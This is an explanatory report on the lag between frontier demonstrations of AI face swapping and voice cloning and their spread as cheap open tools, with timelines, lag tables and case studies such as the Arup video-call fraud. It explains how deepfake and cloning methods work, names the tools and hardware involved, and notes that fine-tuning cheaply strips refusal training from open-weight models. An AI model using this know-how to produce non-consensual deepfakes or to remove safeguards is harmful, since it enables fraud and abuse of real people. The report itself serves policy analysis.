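# How Quickly Frontier AI Misuse Capabilities Become Cheap, Widely Available Tools

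## What is being timed and how the lag is defined

Artificial intelligence has made it easier to deceive people with face-swapped videos, imitated voices and realistic images of events that never happened, and to attack computer systems by writing malicious code and finding and exploiting software flaws. Each ability tends to appear first in a research paper, or in a model that outsiders can use only on its developer's terms. Some time later, anyone with a suitable computer can download software that does the same job. The length of this lag depends a good deal on which events are chosen to mark its start and end.

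The lag matters because it limits how long a restriction can be effective. A developer can vet its customers, block dangerous requests, or give security teams early access to a new model, but these measures apply only to its own model. Once an equally capable model without restrictions comes out, an attacker can use that instead. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced models, describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls it an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare.

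### Closed models and open weights

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a much smaller amount of code that runs them. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and outsiders use the model by sending requests to those servers through a website or a programming interface (an API). The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reserves the term "open source" for models whose training data and code are also public, but people can misuse a model without these.

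Modifying a model usually means fine-tuning it, which is training the finished model a little further on chosen examples to change its weights. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by researchers at AI companies, universities and think tanks, gives the example of adapting a general language model to detect propaganda. Fine-tuning needs far less data and computing power than training a model from scratch. It can also undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and AISI rates this as quick and cheap to do.

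Publishing a model's weights therefore permanently releases any harmful capabilities it has. The developer of a closed model controls access to it, and so can watch for abuse, ban accounts, repair a filter that people have learned to evade, or withdraw the model. Once people have copies of an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer can only delete its own download page. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. It also credits such models with real benefits, including private hosting and a stable version that no provider can change or switch off.

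### Five dates and two lags

Five dates can mark a capability's path from laboratory to ordinary use.

1. **Demonstration**: the first public evidence, in a paper, demo or model announcement, that the capability exists at a stated quality.
2. **First public service**: the date when ordinary customers can use it through a website or API, under whatever safeguards the developer applies.
3. **Open equivalent**: the first downloadable system that matches the demonstrated quality.
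4. **Consumer-grade**: the date when an open system of that quality runs on hardware an individual can buy, or can rent for a few dollars, without specialist skill.
5. **Easy tool for non-experts**: an app or site that hides the model entirely, so that the user supplies only a photograph, a recording or a sentence.

Some capabilities skip a step, and the order can vary. For example, an easy-to-use website may appear before consumer-grade software if someone runs a large open model on rented servers and sells access to it.

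The last three dates differ because a model can be available without being accessible, as *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) explains. Its example is Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model whose weights Meta published. Running it locally took at least eight data-center chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers. Renting lowers the expense, but setting up a model still takes skill. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies published by Rethink Priorities in 2022, includes an estimate that running BLOOM, an open model similar in size to OpenAI's GPT-3, would cost $240 a day in computing. Setting it up would take a very good computer science graduate with some relevant training about three months. A simple interface then removes the need for skill, for good and bad users alike. Solaiman and colleagues point to deepfake apps built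 on image generators, which people have used to make sexual images without consent, some of them by and of minors.

These dates define two intervals. The *diffusion lag* runs from the demonstration to consumer-grade open availability at the same quality. The *catch-up lag* runs from a closed model's release to the release of the first open-weight model that matches its score. The catch-up lag is usually shorter because it starts later and ends earlier, and most published measurements report it. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the AI research organisation Epoch AI, gives figures of both kinds for 2025. Open-weight models trailed the best models by around three months on average, while models small enough for a consumer graphics card took up to a year to match the frontier.

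The choice of dates can greatly change the measured lag. In a hypothetical case, a company finishes a voice-cloning model in January of year one, publishes a paper with sample recordings in June, and opens a paid service in December. Another group releases an equally good open-weight model the following June, and by December of year two a version of that model runs on a gaming computer. The diffusion lag is 18 months and the catch-up lag is six. Counting to the gaming computer from the end of training would give 23 months, and counting from the launch of the paid service would give 12. For a bank that must replace voice recognition as a security check, 18 months is the useful figure, because the June paper was its first warning. A security firm that needs the model itself to build a detector gets access only in December, six months before the open weights are released.

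### Why the dates are hard to fix

The quality of a capability improves during the period being timed. An interval that starts with a blurry demonstration and ends with the first free tool that produces convincing results combines the spread of one capability with the invention of a better one. The lag therefore needs to be measured separately for each level of quality, with start and end points specific to that level.

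Toner bases her case against indefinite restriction on the difference between policies aimed at the frontier, meaning whatever the best models can do at a given moment, and policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack a power grid. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so relatively few organisations can stay at the frontier. But the cost of reaching any fixed level falls quickly once somebody has reached it. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion. A steady gap between open and closed models is therefore no evidence that a restriction is working, because open models could trail by the same number of months forever and every particular capability would still become widely available.

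The measured lag also depends on the test used to decide that one model "matches" another. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the lag at four months on an index of mostly academic benchmarks, but at up to eight months when models were compared by the length of task, in human working time, that they can complete with a 50% success rate. AISI suggests that developers behind the frontier may tune their models harder for well-known benchmarks, or that open models may do worse on long tasks. Even on a single test, the lag depends on what counts as catching up. Using its own composite score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI found an average lag for early 2026 of four months if an open model has caught up once the closed model is no longer significantly better, and six months if the open model must score higher outright.

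The start date is hard to determine because a developer may have a capability long before showing it to anyone. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). It kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months, according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI delayed publishing its GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind delayed its paper on the language model Gopher by nine, both partly to slow wide access to a powerful model.

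Redwood Research thinks competition has since shortened these silences, and at least one recent case fits. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, internally on 24 February 2026, and the model's *System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April, six weeks later. It is less clear whether the silences will stay short. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&amp;D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, while only a fifth expected a public release.

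How much a late demonstration distorts the diffusion lag depends on whether imitators were waiting for it. If they start work only after seeing the demonstration, their open version is delayed by the same amount and the lag doesn't change. If they were already working on the capability, their version isn't delayed, so the lag looks short even though the capability had existed for some time. Publication does seem to have mattered for GPT-3. Rethink Priorities guesses that without OpenAI's papers, it would have taken another six months, with a range of one to 18 months, for anyone else to discover either a comparable model or the scaling laws behind it.

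Warning can also come before the demonstration. Toner starts her adaptation buffer when people can clearly forecast a capability. For example, she took OpenAI's report that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats as the moment to begin preparing. So defenders' head start may be longer than the diffusion lag, provided somebody acts on the forecast.

A lag can't be calculated until the open version has arrived, and fast cases finish first, so an average over finished cases is biased short, most of all for recent models. AISI's charts handle this honestly by drawing dotted lines for the closed models that no open model had matched by the third quarter of 2025. Each of these counts as a lag of "at least this many months" instead of being dropped. Other omissions are harder to correct. Epoch AI notes that leading companies do not always release their most capable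 models, and a model without public scores never enters the comparison. Histories of misuse omit even more, because people compile them from things that became a nuisance, and a worrying demonstration that nobody turned into a tool leaves little record.

### The 2023 table of "time to proliferate"

*Frontier AI Regulation* contains an early attempt to quantify this lag. Under the heading "Time to Proliferate", Anderljung and colleagues collected five examples to show that capabilities spread soon after they are developed.

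| Original model | Later model or event | Time given | What the dates mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN (Nvidia; photorealistic faces) | Nvidia's own open release | Immediate | Paper in December 2018, open release in February 2019 |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind; protein structures) | OpenFold | About 2 years | Announcement in November 2020, open reproduction in November 2022 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI; text) | Gopher (DeepMind) | About 7 months | Announcement in May 2020, development of a rival model by December 2020 |
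| LLaMA (Meta; text) | Unauthorised copies of the weights | About 1 week | Release to approved researchers in February 2023, then a leak |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI; conversation) | Alpaca (Stanford University) | About 3 months | Public service, then a cheap imitation in March 2023 |

Anderljung and colleagues chose the five cases in their table as illustrations. They warn that the cases are not necessarily typical or the earliest of their kind, and that some are benign. They offer the table as evidence of a consistent history of spread. Five cases can support that claim but not an average lag, because the rows time different things.

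The AlphaFold 2 row is the only one that measures the time from a demonstration to an open equivalent built by somebody else. StyleGAN's "immediate" is counted from the day Nvidia released the model; counted from the paper, the lag was two months. LLaMA's one week is the time it took for a file that many researchers already had to leak, and involved no reproduction. For Alpaca, a Stanford team fine-tuned LLaMA on sample outputs from an OpenAI model for less than $600, but according to a footnote the method does not match the larger model's capabilities, so the lag starts and ends at different quality levels. The team later took Alpaca offline over cost and safety concerns, but the code and instructions for making it remained public.

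The GPT-3 row shows how much the end date can matter. Its seven-month lag is the time until DeepMind had developed Gopher, but the public did not learn of Gopher until December 2021, 19 months after GPT-3, and could not download it. Rethink Priorities counts 23 months until an equally good model with shared weights, Meta's OPT-175B, though researchers had to apply for access.

Anderljung and colleagues also estimate more generally that when a model is available only through an API, others commonly reproduce or improve on its results within one to two years. This estimate describes how quickly companies and laboratories catch up. No row of the table has a consumer-grade date, and in 2023, as they noted, frontier models could rarely run on consumer hardware.

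## Face swapping

Face swapping replaces the face in a photograph or video with someone else's, keeping the original expression, head position and lighting. Open developers had no closed model to catch up with. An anonymous hobbyist released the first widely used tool, while leading academic laboratories did not release their code. The diffusion lag must therefore start from either the research papers or the hobbyist's own videos, and the choice changes the lag by about a year.

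### The research demonstrations

At a 2016 conference, researchers in Germany and at Stanford University presented Face2Face, a system that used an ordinary webcam to transfer an actor's expressions in real time to a person in a recorded video, such as a politician in a YouTube clip. *Face2Face* (Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues, 2020), a later posting of the conference paper, reports about 28 frames a second on a desktop computer with a single Titan X graphics card. Individuals could therefore already buy hardware capable of manipulating video live. But Face2Face changes a person's expression, not their identity, so it is related to face swapping but can't serve as its start date.

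A better start date is November 2016, when *Fast Face-swap Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Korshunova, Shi and colleagues, 2016) adapted a technique for repainting photographs in an artist's style, treating a person's identity as the style. The researchers used about 60 photographs of Nicolas Cage to train a neural network that redrew any face as his and kept the original pose and expression. Training took 2.5 hours for small images and 12 hours for larger ones on a data-center chip, and each new identity needed its own network. The method produced only still images. Profiles came out worse than frontal views, and some outputs kept so much of the original face that Cage was hard to recognise.

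Older methods took more work or gave users less control. Korshunova and colleagues describe an earlier system for video as complex and heavily dependent on manual guidance. *On Face Segmentation, Face Swapping, and Face Perception* (2017) reports that many other methods searched large photo albums for faces that would be easy to swap. That approach is of little use to someone with a particular victim in mind.

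### The Reddit forum and FakeApp

On 2 November 2017, a Reddit user named "deepfakes" opened a forum of the same name for putting famous women's faces into pornographic videos. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a survey by the Amsterdam detection-technology company Deeptrace, gives the date. The technology news site Motherboard reported on the videos on 11 December, according to Journalism Design's *Deepfakes Chronologie*.

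Four days later, somebody put the code on GitHub. The *deepfakes_faceswap* entry in Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, lists the repository at under nine kilobytes and includes a message from deepfakes offering the whole project, including the training images. The code may already have circulated on the forum, so it was openly released by 15 December at the latest. Volunteers began a more lasting version on 19 December, according to RepositoryStats' *deepfakes / faceswap*, and another programmer's variant followed on 23 December, according to Ecosyste.ms' *faceswap-GAN*.

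These programs still required some ability to code. According to DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn*, another Reddit user posted FakeApp in early January 2018, which made the process much easier. Its launch announcement, quoted by Reason, promised that users could do everything from collecting pictures to producing a video without installing Python or reading any code. The Next Web (2018) reported on 25 January that FakeApp's developer had no connection with the user deepfakes, and that the forum had grown to 15,000 members in the six weeks since the first press coverage.

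Reddit closed the forum on 7 February 2018, nearly eight weeks after the code appeared on GitHub, but the community continued on other sites. In 2019 Ajder and colleagues found 20 forums and websites devoted to making deepfakes. The 13 that disclosed their membership had 95,791 members in total, though some people were probably counted more than once.

DeepFaceLab, which became the leading face-swapping program, appeared on GitHub on 4 June 2018 (Ecosyste.ms, *DeepFaceLab*). The paper describing it, *DeepFaceLab* (Petrov, Gao and colleagues, 2020), gives "freelancer" as the affiliation of seven of its eleven authors. A copy of the project's page (GitHub, *DeepFaceLab*) claims that the program was used to make more than 95% of deepfake videos, but doesn't explain how that figure was estimated.

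### How the 2017 method worked

The method uses two kinds of neural network. An encoder compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation of the picture from that list. To swap the faces of two people, A and B, the user trains one encoder, *E*, on pictures of both people, and a separate decoder for each person, *D*<sub>A</sub> and *D*<sub>B</sub>. Training adjusts all three networks until *D*<sub>A</sub>(*E*(*a*)) closely resembles each picture *a* of person A, and *D*<sub>B</sub>(*E*(*b*)) closely resembles each picture *b* of person B.

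Because both people's pictures go through the same encoder, it tends to capture what the pictures have in common, such as the angle of the head or how far the mouth is open. Each person's decoder learns what makes that person's face distinctive. To swap the faces, the program runs a video frame of B through the encoder and rebuilds it with A's decoder instead of B's. The result, *D*<sub>A</sub>(*E*(*b*)), shows A's face with B's expression. The program then blends the new face into the frame and repeats this for the rest of the video.

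A's decoder starts training with no information about A's face. It can draw a profile or a smile in dim light only if it has been trained on enough similar pictures, so a convincing result took hundreds of images. One commercial service that Ajder and colleagues examined asked for 250 photographs and two days of processing. Each new pair of faces required a new round of training. Petrov and colleagues limited training to three hours on a gaming graphics card in their tests, which used faces only 96 pixels wide.

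### Why a hobbyist could do it

Nothing on this list was hard to get in 2017. DW reported that the user "deepfakes" built the program from open-source software. Gaming graphics cards could do the training, and DeepFaceLab could later complete a swap with just two gigabytes of video memory. Film and television supplied the pictures. Korshunova and colleagues had already noted that a suitable collection is easy to obtain for people who are photographed often.

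The need for hundreds of pictures helped determine who was harmed. On the five largest deepfake pornography sites that Ajder and colleagues analysed, 99% of the people whose faces appeared were actresses or musicians. Demand for celebrity pornography no doubt explains much of this, but the method also works best on people who are filmed for their work.

Academic face swapping lacked a usable program. According to the GitHub page *deepfakes_faceswap*, it had been ignored outside universities because its code was "confusing and fragmentary". Some researchers deliberately withheld theirs. Siwei Lyu, who specializes in detecting fakes, told IEEE Spectrum in *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* that his group never published any code because it was too dangerous. By then, most of the world's amateur deepfakes were made with code from eight GitHub repositories,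 all of them versions of the Reddit user's original.

Withholding the academic code may have kept the better methods out of circulation for a time, though it couldn't stop one person from assembling a cruder method from free parts. Other experts in the same article thought the public face swaps of 2019 were unconvincing to anyone who didn't want to believe them, while the laboratories' videos were highly realistic.

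### One photo instead of hundreds

A network trained in advance on many people doesn't need hundreds of pictures of each new face. It learns how faces differ and how any face changes with angle and expression. To swap a face, it takes the identity from one photograph and the pose and expression from the picture being altered. Training still takes a long time, but a developer does it once and every user benefits.

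*FSNet* (November 2018) demonstrated face swapping in still images using one picture of each person. Its network was first trained on a large collection of faces and then needed no further adjustment. A popular open tool, roop, appeared about four and a half years later. The Ecosyste.ms entry *Roop* dates it to 28 May 2023 and includes its slogan, "No dataset, no training." Roop applied a pretrained network to each frame of a video, so the capability in *FSNet* was close to what video required, although a sequence of good stills can flicker when played.

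Roop's author did not train that network, and credits InsightFace, a face-analysis project, for its library and models. A hobbyist in 2017 could collect pictures of two people and train a model on them overnight, but a general face-swapping network requires a large dataset and considerably more computing power. Hobbyists could build easy tools on such a network only once somebody had published one, which probably explains part of the long wait.

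The developers of DeepFaceLive, a program for live face swapping, still recommend the older method of training a model on the particular face, because it gives better quality and likeness. The single-photo method takes less effort and widens the range of possible victims, since almost everybody has one clear photograph online.

Roop's author stopped work in 2023 after a collaborator added a "problematic video" to the project's documentation, but the software still works, according to GitHub's *Roop* page. By May 2024, users of its successor, FaceFusion, could choose from several face-swapping models, as its GitHub page shows. DeepFaceLab's owner archived that project on 13 November 2024, but its code remained available to read and copy, according to GitHub's *DeepFaceLab* page.

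### Swapping faces live

A face swap during a video call has to process each frame in a few hundredths of a second. Most of the computing goes into training, so speed had not been the main obstacle for some time. Korshunova and colleagues could already swap faces in still images in or near real time once their network was trained.

The Daily Dot reported that DeepFaceLab's main developer released DeepFaceLive in 2021, bringing face swapping to Skype and Zoom. The program ran on Windows 10, and its GitHub page recommends a gaming card of the RTX 2070 class or better. Users could choose a ready-made face or train their own, and later they could also use a single photo.

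Deep-Live-Cam grew out of roop's code, and its main selling point was that it needed only a single photo to swap a face. Its repository dates from 24 September 2023, but the press began covering it only in August 2024, when it climbed GitHub's popularity charts. Creative Bloq's *OK, this viral AI live stream software is truly terrifying* is typical of the coverage. By that November, 39,728 users had bookmarked the project, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Deep-Live-Cam* entry. The alarm came eleven months after the repository was created, so press attention is a poor guide to when a tool became available.

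By July 2025 the developers were advertising live face swapping in three clicks. Installing the free version still took technical skill, so they also offered a ready-built one for non-technical users with a recent Mac or a separate graphics card. A computer without such a card could run the program, but slowly. After a download of about 300 megabytes, the program runs entirely on the user's own machine, so copies from 2025 should still work in 2026. The swapping model's licence permits only non-commercial research, but a fraudster can ignore it.

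### What people did with it

Ajder and colleagues made the earliest broad count of deepfake videos online. In June and July 2019 they found 14,678, up from 7,964 in December 2018, and 96% were pornographic. Every pornographic video they analysed showed a woman. The four largest deepfake pornography sites for which they had viewing figures had received more than 134 million views.

The total, read as a minimum, is more reliable than the pornographic percentage. The researchers counted pornography by searching popular sites and collecting everything on dedicated ones. On YouTube, a search for "deepfake" mostly returned videos about the subject, so they counted only videos from channels that specialised in making deepfakes. This probably missed many harmless swaps by occasional users and raised the pornographic share. They also covered little outside the English-speaking internet, largely skipped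 the dark web, and could not count videos shared privately. Even so, they found only about 620 non-pornographic videos, so the undercount would have to be enormous to change the finding that most deepfakes were pornographic. This abuse later expanded beyond face swaps to include "undressing" apps, which alter photographs of clothed people.

Evidence of fraud by video call came later and consists of individual cases. In the best known, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British design company, sent HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to criminals in 15 transfers. Police received a report of the fraud on 29 January 2024, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). The employee had joined a video conference in which the chief financial officer and other colleagues were all fake, police told Kong for *‘Everyone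 looked real’*. In May 2024, Arup confirmed to Fortune (2024) that the criminals had used fake voices and images.

The police account suggests that the criminals played a recording rather than swapping faces live. According to The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million*, the "CFO" was a prepared video that mostly gave instructions, after which the meeting ended in a hurry. The criminals also used WhatsApp messages, emails and one-to-one video calls to make the story believable. If the conference was a recording, they may have needed nothing newer than the trained face swaps of 2018, plus enough footage of the executives. The date of the crime therefore doesn't establish which generation of tools made it possible.

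### Two quality levels, two lags

For swaps that need many pictures, FakeApp appeared 14 months after the paper by Korshunova and colleagues, but only two months after the Reddit forum opened. The two-month lag fits the definition better, because the paper showed still images and the forum showed video. The 14-month lag better measures how much warning defenders had.

Both figures depend on FakeApp being as easy to use as its author promised. Ajder and colleagues judged in 2019 that many such programs still required programming knowledge and a powerful graphics card. A stricter end date would be the summer of 2019, when they found services selling finished videos for as little as $2.99. With that end date, the lag is about 20 months from the forum, or 32 from the paper.

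The lag for single-photo face swapping is 54 months if measured from *FSNet* to roop, which had a one-click interface but was difficult to install. It is 80 months if measured to the ready-built version of Deep-Live-Cam. Both figures are upper limits, because roop relied on a model that others had already published and a less popular tool may have come first. Some of that time was also spent improving the results.

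| Milestone | Trained on many pictures of one face | Pretrained, one photo |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, still images | November 2016 (Korshunova and colleagues) | November 2018 (*FSNet*) |
| Demonstration, video | 2 November 2017 (Reddit forum) | No separate date |
| Open tool | By 15 December 2017 (code on GitHub) | By 28 May 2023 (roop) |
| Usable without programming | Early January 2018 (FakeApp) | By July 2025 (ready-built Deep-Live-Cam) |
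| Live video calls | 2021 (DeepFaceLive) | By August 2024 (Deep-Live-Cam) |
| **Diffusion lag** | **2 months from video, 14 from still images** | **54 months to roop, at most 80 to a ready-built program** |

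## Voice cloning

Voice cloning software speaks any text in a particular person's voice. A related method, voice conversion, makes a recording of one speaker sound like another. Large companies demonstrated most of the advances in voice cloning, whereas hobbyists drove the spread of face swapping. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI each withheld a system that could clone a voice from only seconds of speech, so the time between their announcements and the public release of comparable tools gives a rough measure of what withholding a model can achieve.

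### How a program copies a voice

*Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Google, describes a system of three separately trained networks. The first, a speaker encoder, turns a few seconds of speech into a list of 256 numbers that describe how the person sounds. It is trained on recordings of thousands of people until clips of the same person give similar numbers, whatever the words or background noise. The second network, the synthesizer, takes the typed text and those numbers and produces a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch from moment to moment. A spectrogram lacks some of the information needed to play the sound, so a third network, the vocoder, generates the audio from it.

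The speaker encoder made voice cloning fast. A network built for a single voice could need about 20 hours of that person's speech, according to *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (Arık, Chen and colleagues, 2018). The researchers, at the Chinese company Baidu, tested two ways to clone a voice from a few clips, both using a network already trained on many voices. Fine-tuning the whole network gave slightly better clones, but it took up to five minutes, required transcripts, and produced a separate set of about 25 million parameters for each person. Using a speaker encoder took less than four seconds, required only the audio, and stored 512 numbers per voice.

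A short list of numbers can store only limited information about a voice. In Google's tests, listeners' ratings of how closely a cloned voice matched the original rose from 2.85 out of 5 with one second of sample audio to 3.31 with three seconds, and longer samples did not raise them further.

*Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, January 2023) introduced Microsoft's VALL-E, which replaced the spectrogram with codes from a neural codec, a network designed to compress audio. The codec turns each second of sound into 75 frames of eight codes, and a language model learns to predict these codes much as a chatbot predicts words. Given a text and a three-second sample of a voice, the model generates codes for the text in that voice, and the codec turns them back into sound. Because the model works from the sample itself, it can also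 copy the speaker's emotion and the echo of the room. Training worked well even with imperfect recordings, so Microsoft could use 60,000 hours of speech, at least 100 times as much as earlier systems used.

Meta trained Voicebox to fill in a missing stretch of speech from the audio around it. Meta AI's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) reports that the model was up to 20 times faster than VALL-E and made fewer word errors.

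Later developers improved the codec. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes one that needs only 150 codes per second, in 15 frames of ten, compared with 600 for VALL-E. The report's model can take a voice sample as codes or through a speaker encoder, and the encoder now gives the closer match.

### Recognisable imitation, 2016 to 2019

Adobe gave an early public demonstration of a prototype called VoCo in November 2016. The developer Zeyu Jin added words to a recording live on stage by typing them (No Film School, 2016). According to *Technology edits voices like text* (Emery, 2017), VoCo searched the existing recording for fragments of sound and stitched them together. Listeners mistook its edits for untouched recordings more than 60% of the time. But VoCo inserted words into a long recording, and its developers were still working on whole sentences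 in 2017. Adobe never sold it. In 2017, the Montreal start-up Lyrebird demonstrated a system that could imitate a person's voice in whole sentences, using about a minute of their speech.

June 2018 is a better start date for cloning from a few seconds of audio, because the Google paper published that month reports both the method and the quality. Listeners rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how alike the speakers in two recordings sounded. Clones of people not heard in training scored 3.28 against real recordings of the same people. Two real recordings of the same person scored 4.67, and recordings of two different people of the same sex scored 2.25. The clones were recognisable, but Jia and colleagues concluded that nobody would confuse them with the real speaker.

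Google published sample recordings but no code. Corentin Jemine, a master's student at the University of Liège, rebuilt the system and wrote in his thesis, *Real-time Voice Cloning* (Jemine, 2019), that he knew of no other public version as of May 2019. He defended the thesis in late June, and the *Real-Time Voice Cloning* code was public by 27 August. He built its graphical interface so that people could clone voices "on consumer hardware with little data, time and effort". *Multi Tacotron Voice Cloning*, a Russian and English version, says it needs a graphics card, but not an expensive one.

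The diffusion lag was therefore 12 to 14 months, if Jemine's version was as good as Google's. He could not run a listening test, and he reported unnatural pauses and a prototype that failed on some uncommon voices. Google also had better data, having trained its speaker encoder on private recordings of 18,000 people. When Jia and colleagues instead trained one on public recordings of 8,400 people, the similarity score fell from 3.03 to 2.54. An outsider could copy the design within a year but would have had trouble matching the quality of Google's results.

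### Near-human cloning from a few seconds

VALL-E came much closer to real speech than YourTTS, the best earlier system that outsiders could download. In a test with 40 speakers from a collection of audiobooks, VALL-E's clones scored 4.38 for similarity, against 3.45 for YourTTS and 4.5 for real recordings, though only six people rated similarity. In a second test, whose speakers had more varied accents, VALL-E scored 3.81 and real recordings 4.29, so its clones were near-human mainly for the kind of speech in its training data. Microsoft announced a successor in June 2024, and *VALL-E 2* (2024) describes it as the first system of this kind to reach human parity.

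ElevenLabs, a start-up, opened its cloning service to the public in the same month as the first VALL-E paper. It is harder to say when a downloadable model became as good as VALL-E, because Microsoft never released VALL-E and outsiders could not test later models against it. Wang and colleagues, who developed VALL-E, could not measure the speaker similarity of Google's AudioLM because it was also unreleased.

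Measured from January 2023, the diffusion lag for voice cloning is about nine months if it ends with XTTS, or 21 months if it ends with F5-TTS. XTTS, an open-weight model from the start-up Coqui, could clone a voice from a few seconds of audio by autumn 2023. F5-TTS, released in October 2024, is a safer end date because it has scores on Seed-TTS-Eval, a widely used test. In this test, a separate network rates how closely the cloned voice resembles the real one, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. *FireRedTTS3* (2026) lists F5-TTS at 67.0 in English, close to the 69.2 of MiniMax-Speech, a newer closed model. Both XTTS and F5-TTS could run on a gaming computer.

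On the same test, open models took at most two years to surpass a stronger closed system, Seed-TTS, which the Chinese company ByteDance described in June 2024. Seed-TTS had an average similarity of 77.8, while F5-TTS scored 71.4. The open model dots.tts reached 79.2 in June 2026, according to *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026), but another open model may have surpassed Seed-TTS earlier.

These comparisons are rough. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) gives MiniMax-Speech an English score of 73.8 instead of 69.2, probably because the developer tested it in two modes. Some systems do better when they also receive a transcript of the sample. In *Confucius4-TTS* (2026), English similarity rose from 70.0 to 71.5 with a method that uses a transcript. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* also found that two common scoring networks often rank the same systems differently.

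### The best open models in late 2026

No model is best at everything, but in October 2026 dots.tts still had the highest average similarity in the comparison published in *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026). It needs about three seconds of audio to clone a voice, and its licence allows commercial use. Its two billion parameters take up about four gigabytes at ordinary precision, so they fit on a gaming graphics card.

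ZONOS3-Mini, which the San Francisco company Zyphra released in November 2026, needs much less hardware. Clark and colleagues report that it runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone. The example code on Zyphra's *ZONOS3-Mini* page uses a voice sample of five to ten seconds. In a test covering 35 languages, it scored 81.2 for voice similarity, the highest of any open model that doesn't need a transcript of the sample. Two models that use a transcript reached 83.1. Against closed systems in four languages, it ranked first for similarity on everyday recordings and second on clean ones, with slightly more mistakes in the words. Zyphra designed the test but has published it for others to run.

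The Zyphra results also show that similarity scores are becoming less useful for measuring how well a clone can deceive. Pairs of genuine recordings of the same person averaged only 73.8, well below the clones' scores. A clone copies one sample, whereas a person may sound different in another room or mood, so a higher score no longer means that a clone is more likely to fool a relative. On everyday recordings, however, genuine speech still scored slightly higher than ZONOS3-Mini, 79.3 to 77.3.

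The few seconds of audio that developers advertise are a minimum. For *Alania-2* (2026), a Turkish system, similarity to the original voice rose from 0.56 with five seconds of audio to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. The system skipped between 29% and 49% of the words when background noise was only 12 decibels quieter than the speech. Half a minute of a podcast is therefore much more useful to an impersonator than a short clip from a noisy party.

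Using these models no longer takes programming skill. Botmonster Tech's *Voicebox clones your voice and gives it to Claude Code* (2026) describes a free desktop app, unrelated to Meta's model, that offers seven speech engines. The user installs the app, downloads an engine and records a sample, and everything runs on the user's computer.

### What withholding achieved

| System withheld | Public announcement | Cloning available elsewhere |
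|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's VALL-E | January 2023 | ElevenLabs, from the same month |
| Meta's Voicebox | 16 June 2023 | ElevenLabs, for five months |
| OpenAI's Voice Engine | 29 March 2024 | ElevenLabs, for 14 months; XTTS, since the previous autumn |

Withholding the three systems did not stop paying customers from cloning voices, because ElevenLabs' first model could also clone a voice from a short sample. That model may have been worse than the withheld systems, but no shared test compares them.

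Withholding model weights probably did more to delay copies that nobody could control. If Microsoft had published VALL-E's weights with its paper, people could have downloaded them about nine months before XTTS and 21 months before F5-TTS. Microsoft and Meta limited the delay by publishing their methods. Microsoft built VALL-E with an existing codec, public audiobook recordings and 16 data-center chips, all within reach of a small company. Meta's paper described how Voicebox worked, and F5-TTS belongs to the same family of models.

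OpenAI waited longer to announce its voice-cloning model. According to its *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), OpenAI built Voice Engine in late 2022 and used it for the preset voices in its products. It began private tests of cloning in late 2023. Testers had to get the speaker's explicit consent and could not let their own users create voices, and OpenAI watermarked the output. When OpenAI announced the model in March 2024, it urged banks to phase out voice recognition as a security check. The advice was sound, but by then customers had been able to buy voice cloning for over a year, and Wang and colleagues had warned in January 2023 that VALL-E could fool voice identification.

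Microsoft later released a speech model called VibeVoice openly on 25 August 2025. It removed the code on 5 September after finding that people had used the model in ways the company had not intended, according to its project log (Microsoft, 2025). Volunteers had already posted a copy. More than a year later, Clark and colleagues included the seven-billion-parameter version in their comparison, and their own much smaller model beat it on similarity and accuracy. In December 2025, Microsoft released a smaller VibeVoice model with only ready-made voices, to reduce the risk of deepfakes, and asked anyone who wanted a custom voice to contact the team.

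### Consent checks and fraud

Commercial services can ask for proof that a speaker agreed to the cloning. Google's Gemini service, for example, clones a voice from 30 seconds of audio after a consent check (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*). But a Consumer Reports review published in March 2025 found that four of six voice-cloning products, including ElevenLabs, let its researchers clone a voice from publicly available audio without any technical check of the speaker's consent.

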